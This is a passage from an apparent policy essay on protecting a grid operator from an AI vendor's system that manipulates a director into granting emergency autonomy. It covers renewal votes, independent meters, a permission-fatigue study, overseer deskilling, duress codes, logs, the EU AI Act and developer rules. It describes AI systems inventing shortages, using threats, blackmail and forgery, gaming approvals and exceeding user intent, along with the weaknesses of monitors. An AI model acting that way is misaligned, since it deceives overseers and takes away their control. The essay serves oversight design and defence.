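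On a company board with 20 members, the first approval would take 11 votes, and successive renewals would take 12, 14 and 16. A vendor could easily win 11 votes in the week after a blackout, but it would need much wider agreement to keep its authority into the following year. The periods would have to be shorter for a grant of AI autonomy, perhaps days and then weeks. Once a renewal required 16 votes, however, any five members could block one that the grid needed, or demand favours for their votes. Rising majorities also work less well if the operator becomes more dependent on the system each month, because members may then see no practical way to vote against it.

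The people who decide on renewal should be away from the control room, have nothing to gain from the result, and get their evidence from someone other than the vendor. The director can explain what happened, but shouldn't have to choose between admitting a mistake and extending the authority. A small operator may have nobody suitable, and would then need to share a review panel with other operators or ask its regulator to provide one.

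An operator could go further and bar anyone from granting lasting authority during an emergency. Albert and Roznai's *Emergency Unamendability* discusses constitutions that forbid their own amendment during an emergency, which prevents leaders from exploiting the crisis but also from adapting the constitution to it. Under a similar rule, the director could authorise the system for the night but not for 90 days. A 90-day authorisation would be void, so a vendor that knew the rule would gain nothing by threatening the director.

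The vendor might pressure the board instead, or try to prolong the shortage. The rule would also prevent a deal in the rare case where only a lasting grant could end the danger. Still, a board is harder to frighten at two in the morning than one director, and the rule takes almost no money or effort to adopt.

### Independent checks of the emergency

A separate meter can expose an invented shortage like the one in variant C, though it will sometimes be wrong. Suppose one in six of the shortages that the system reports is invented, and that the meter confirms 98% of real shortages but only 10% of invented ones. The chance that a reported shortage is invented then falls from about 17% to 2% if the meter confirms it, and rises to 90% if the meter doesn't.

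These invented figures are based on the assumption that the meter's errors are independent of the system's. A meter that gets its data from the vendor's sensors will repeat the same false reading, so its confirmation provides no evidence. Besides paying for the meter and maintaining it, the operator has to trace where each reading comes from. It should also decide in advance what the director may do if the meter fails, since an attacker who wanted an approval could disable the meter first.

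Checking that a shortage is real won't show whether the vendor created it. To catch that, someone has to monitor the reserves during ordinary weeks and ask questions when they fall. Reports about people are harder to verify, but a board that hears of a rival's imminent launch can at least ask someone other than its executives to trace the news to its source.

### What people and software catch

Someone still has to judge the evidence, and people often do this badly when they face many requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on this. In auto mode, Claude Code, the company's programming assistant, replaces most permission prompts with an automated check that blocks actions it classes as destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment.

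A research firm recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the researchers were measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the prompt's text had changed.

The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. An automated check blocked the same command in 937 sessions, or 89%. The testers approved 800 of the commands that the check blocked and refused only 6 of those it allowed. If both had to give permission, 110 dangerous commands would still have gone through. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

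The testers may have been less careful than programmers normally are because they had no projects of their own at stake, or more careful because they knew about the evaluation. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the check blocked in the study, which matters because a check that blocked everything would have caught every dangerous command. Excessive blocking probably isn't a serious problem, since Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions that Claude took for the company's employees.

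Anthropic has an interest in the result. It published the study to explain why it was making auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers, and it says that business customers who use the mode complete about 25% more code changes. In effect, the company was asking users to let its system do more on its own. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own mode, and an AI model graded the harm.

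The testers were under no pressure and the command was plainly dangerous, whereas the director faces a request that looks reasonable and has a strong reason to grant it. The study is therefore better evidence about routine prompts than about a 90-day authority. Anthropic's other data suggest that people examine larger decisions more carefully. Users approve 97% of individual permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents. An operator should therefore present a renewal as a plan with alternatives rather than as another permission prompt.

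Automated checks have trouble with doubtful approvals too. The earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what a user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic calls such remarks "approval-shaped evidence", and says it hasn't found a fix whose benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

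Anthropic's check receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't use them to influence it toward a bad decision. A grid operator could likewise give its reviewers the independent readings and the list of requested powers, without the vendor's account of why the powers are urgent. However, Anthropic's check doesn't receive the results of the agent's commands either, and it can't always detect when the agent has made up a detail, so it would not help against an invented shortage. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to the systems a business runs on.

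### Overseers who lose their skill

The testers' refusals fell within a single session, which suggests fatigue or habit. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that oversight also gets worse over months and years, because people who use AI agents stop practising the skills needed to supervise them. They build on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983: the more an automated system does, the less prepared its operators are for the rare occasions when they have to take over.

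Mitchell and colleagues also describe how the problem could reinforce itself. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign that a system did well, and may train later versions on it. A tired user approves whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, so training can favour systems that produce confident, simplified plans. A system could therefore become better at getting approvals without anyone, including its developer, intending to weaken oversight.

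One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions while a long plan is under way. Another objection is that better explanations will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that they would help, but point out that explanations can be wrong, can make people trust a system too much, and require the same attention that heavy use wears down.

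Their argument is plausible, but much of its support comes from older forms of automation, users' own reports and early experiments on tasks such as essay writing. This evidence doesn't show how quickly a grid controller would lose the ability to work without the system, but it gives the operator good reason to find out by testing its controllers regularly.

The argument and Anthropic's study partly conflict. The study supports letting software handle routine prompts, which would spare people the repetition that made the testers careless. But people would then see only the rare cases that the software couldn't decide, and they would have less daily experience to help them. A reasonable compromise is to automate the routine checks and have people practise the work itself.

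### Keeping the ability to work by hand

For the grid operator, this means keeping enough trained controllers to run the grid without the system and having them do so regularly, perhaps one shift a month. Mitchell and colleagues recommend such practice, along with rotating people between assisted and unassisted work. They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the reviewer catches them. An operator could include an occasional false request for emergency authority, as long as nobody can act on it by mistake.

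Manual capacity also makes it easier to suspend a doubtful approval. If suspending a genuine approval would do four times as much harm as leaving a tainted one in force, the reviewer must be more than 80% sure that the need was invented to suspend it under the suspension test. If trained controllers can take over and make the two harms equal, the threshold falls to 50%. The vendor also has less power over a director who has a workable alternative.

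Keeping the ability to run the grid manually is expensive. The operator has to pay people whose work the system could do more cheaply, and the grid may run less efficiently on practice shifts. In a quiet year, the board will see the expense but no benefit. If a vendor offers a discount for closing the manual control room, the operator should weigh it against the value of the protection it would lose.

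Practice can also give false confidence. Running the grid manually on a calm spring afternoon is poor preparation for a winter storm, and the AI system may gradually reorganise the grid in ways that no team could manage by hand. The exercises should therefore include difficult conditions and use the grid as it currently runs. If the controllers fail, the operator should limit further autonomy for the system until they can pass.

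### Duress signals and protection for people who refuse

Some burglar alarms accept a second code that appears to switch them off but silently calls for help. A control room could use a similar code. If the director entered it with the signature, the screen would show a normal approval, but the system would receive authority only for that night, and someone outside the room would receive an alert.

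The signal would also leave a dated record that the director felt under pressure, which would help the operator prove duress later, even if the vendor claimed that the director had signed freely. It would require training and a person on call who can respond discreetly, and it would cause occasional false alarms.

The method works only if the director knows about the pressure, so it does not help against an invented shortage or one whose cause is hidden. The vendor must also be unable to recognise the code. If the vendor's software runs the approval screen, or its AI system can read the operator's manuals, the vendor may soon learn the code. The vendor might also notice that the system has less authority than the vendor demanded, and carry out its threat.

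A blackmailed director may not want to send an alert if the resulting inquiry would expose the secret. The alert should therefore go to someone with a duty of confidentiality, who can protect the grid before anyone asks what the threat was about.

Many approvers will fear blame more than blackmail. If the director refuses and the lights go out, everyone will know who made the decision, but if the operator slowly loses control of its grid after the director signs, the harm may be hard to trace to one signature. The operator can reduce this imbalance by promising in writing not to punish anyone who refuses in good faith, and by covering their legal costs.

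A standing rule helps too, because the director can point to it instead of defending a personal judgement, as Shambaugh could when he turned down the AI agent's code. The rule might limit any authority requested during an emergency to one night and require board approval for anything more. Mitchell and colleagues would also remove targets that discourage careful review, such as rewards for how much work gets done.

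The protection shouldn't cover someone who refuses without looking at the evidence while a hospital loses power. Deciding whether a refusal was reasonable takes an inquiry, and the prospect of one may alone deter people from refusing. Employers can also punish people quietly, by passing them over for promotion or giving them worse shifts. An employer can't do much about a threat from outside, such as an attack on the director's reputation.

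### Rollback and records

If the operator cancels, it must be able to go back to running the grid as it did before. Before giving the system more authority, the operator can save the grid's settings, keep the old procedures and staff rotas, and make sure the controllers' credentials will still work. It can also let the system take reversible actions first. These safeguards take time and storage, and they slow the system down.

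Rollback works well for software settings but less well for a power grid. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that rollback requires a clearly defined safe state, which may not exist if an agent has taken irreversible actions. Returning the grid to its state on the night of the signature would be bad because power was short. The operator therefore needs to prepare a safe way to hand back control as well as a copy of the old settings. Emergency stops have a related weakness because someone has to foresee the events that should trigger them, and agents often work in situations that nobody foresaw.

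Records determine how likely the operator is to discover the engineering and how soon. If good records raise the chance of discovery to 90% and allow cancellation on day 10, the vendor keeps on average only 20% of the benefit of a 90-day grant, compared with two thirds in the earlier example. The most useful records are several months of reserve readings, when the system first detected the shortage, exactly what the director saw, and any alternatives the vendor offered.

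A common way to protect a log is to give each entry a short code calculated from its contents and the previous entry's code. If someone alters an old entry, its code no longer matches and neither do those that follow. A person who controls the whole log could recalculate all the codes, so the operator should regularly send the latest one to an outsider, such as the regulator, who can compare it with the log later.

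This protects log entries only after the system has written them. A false reserve reading will stay in the log unchanged, and an event the system never recorded will be missing from it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest comparing an agent's summary of its work with the raw log of its actions, which could reveal a misleading summary. Full logs contain sensitive information about staff and the grid's weaknesses, so the operator has to limit who can read them.

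Many organisations don't have such records yet. Zorz reports a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in which 70% said they let AI take actions that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier. Although 84% said they could see how AI systems access their data and systems, only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. About half of these organisations might therefore be unable to prove how an approval came about, even if they had a legal right to cancel it.

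### Articles 5 and 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has no specific rule on approvals obtained under pressure, but two of its articles overlap with the problem. Article 5, which has applied since February 2025, bans certain uses of AI outright. It covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique:

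- appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision;
- leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made; and
- causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A system that invents a shortage to get the director's signature could meet all three conditions. But if it then runs the grid competently, it may be hard to show that significant harm was likely. An open threat fits the conditions poorly because the director understands the choice. A real shortage that the vendor secretly caused is also hard to fit, since an AI system may not have deceived anyone. Article 5 separately bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, but this is unlikely to protect a grid operator. Breaking the ban can lead to a heavy fine, but Article 5 doesn't determine whether the director's approval is still valid.

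Article 14 requires providers, the companies that put high-risk systems on the market, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include those used as safety components in electricity supply. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, override or reverse its decisions, and stop it safely. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on automated output.

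The duties on deployers are much weaker. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that a provider must either build in oversight measures or specify them for the deployer, but the Act doesn't clearly require the deployer to carry them out. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system, and suspend its use if certain risks arise. The grid operator could therefore buy a system with a well-designed stop button but have no staff left who could run the grid without the system.

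Article 14 also assumes that the overseer is free to use these powers. It doesn't require an expiry date on emergency authority, an independent check of the emergency, or any protection for an overseer who refuses a request. The duties for high-risk systems don't begin until December 2027 at the earliest, so lawmakers still have time to add such requirements. Operators can adopt most of them without waiting for the law.

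### Rules that developers give their models

Developers can also write rules for how their models treat urgency and doubtful approvals. Anthropic's constitution tells Claude to be sceptical of appeals to urgency or special authority, and often to treat them as a reason to report a concern. Claude should check consequential approvals against other information, especially if the action would be harmful or irreversible. If another AI agent relays an approval it has no authority to give, Claude should treat the message only as a report that someone approved.

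OpenAI's Model Spec similarly tells its models not to give users extra authority just because they claim to be the application's developer. These rules would help guard against a forged approval or a false claim that a manager had already agreed.

Anthropic's automated check has stricter rules about consent. It treats any action the agent initiates as unauthorised unless the user has said otherwise, and it treats "Can we fix this?" as a question, not an instruction. When the check blocks an action, Claude is told to look for a safer approach and not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes to a person. This limit stops an agent from repeating a request until it gets through, and a control room could use a similar one.

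Most of these rules protect a model, or the check that supervises it, from being misled about what someone has approved. An operator also needs protection from a model that creates the urgency. General honesty rules forbid inventing a shortage, but a more specific rule would be easier to test. It could require a model that asks for wider authority in an emergency to state when it first detected the problem, how a person can verify it, what the model could do without new authority, and the shortest grant of authority that would be enough. A model that detected a shortage at noon but reported it at midnight would then have to explain the delay.

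A model may break its rules under pressure, as the simulated blackmail and forgery showed, so the operator's own meter and the expiry date on the authority should work even if the model ignores all its instructions.
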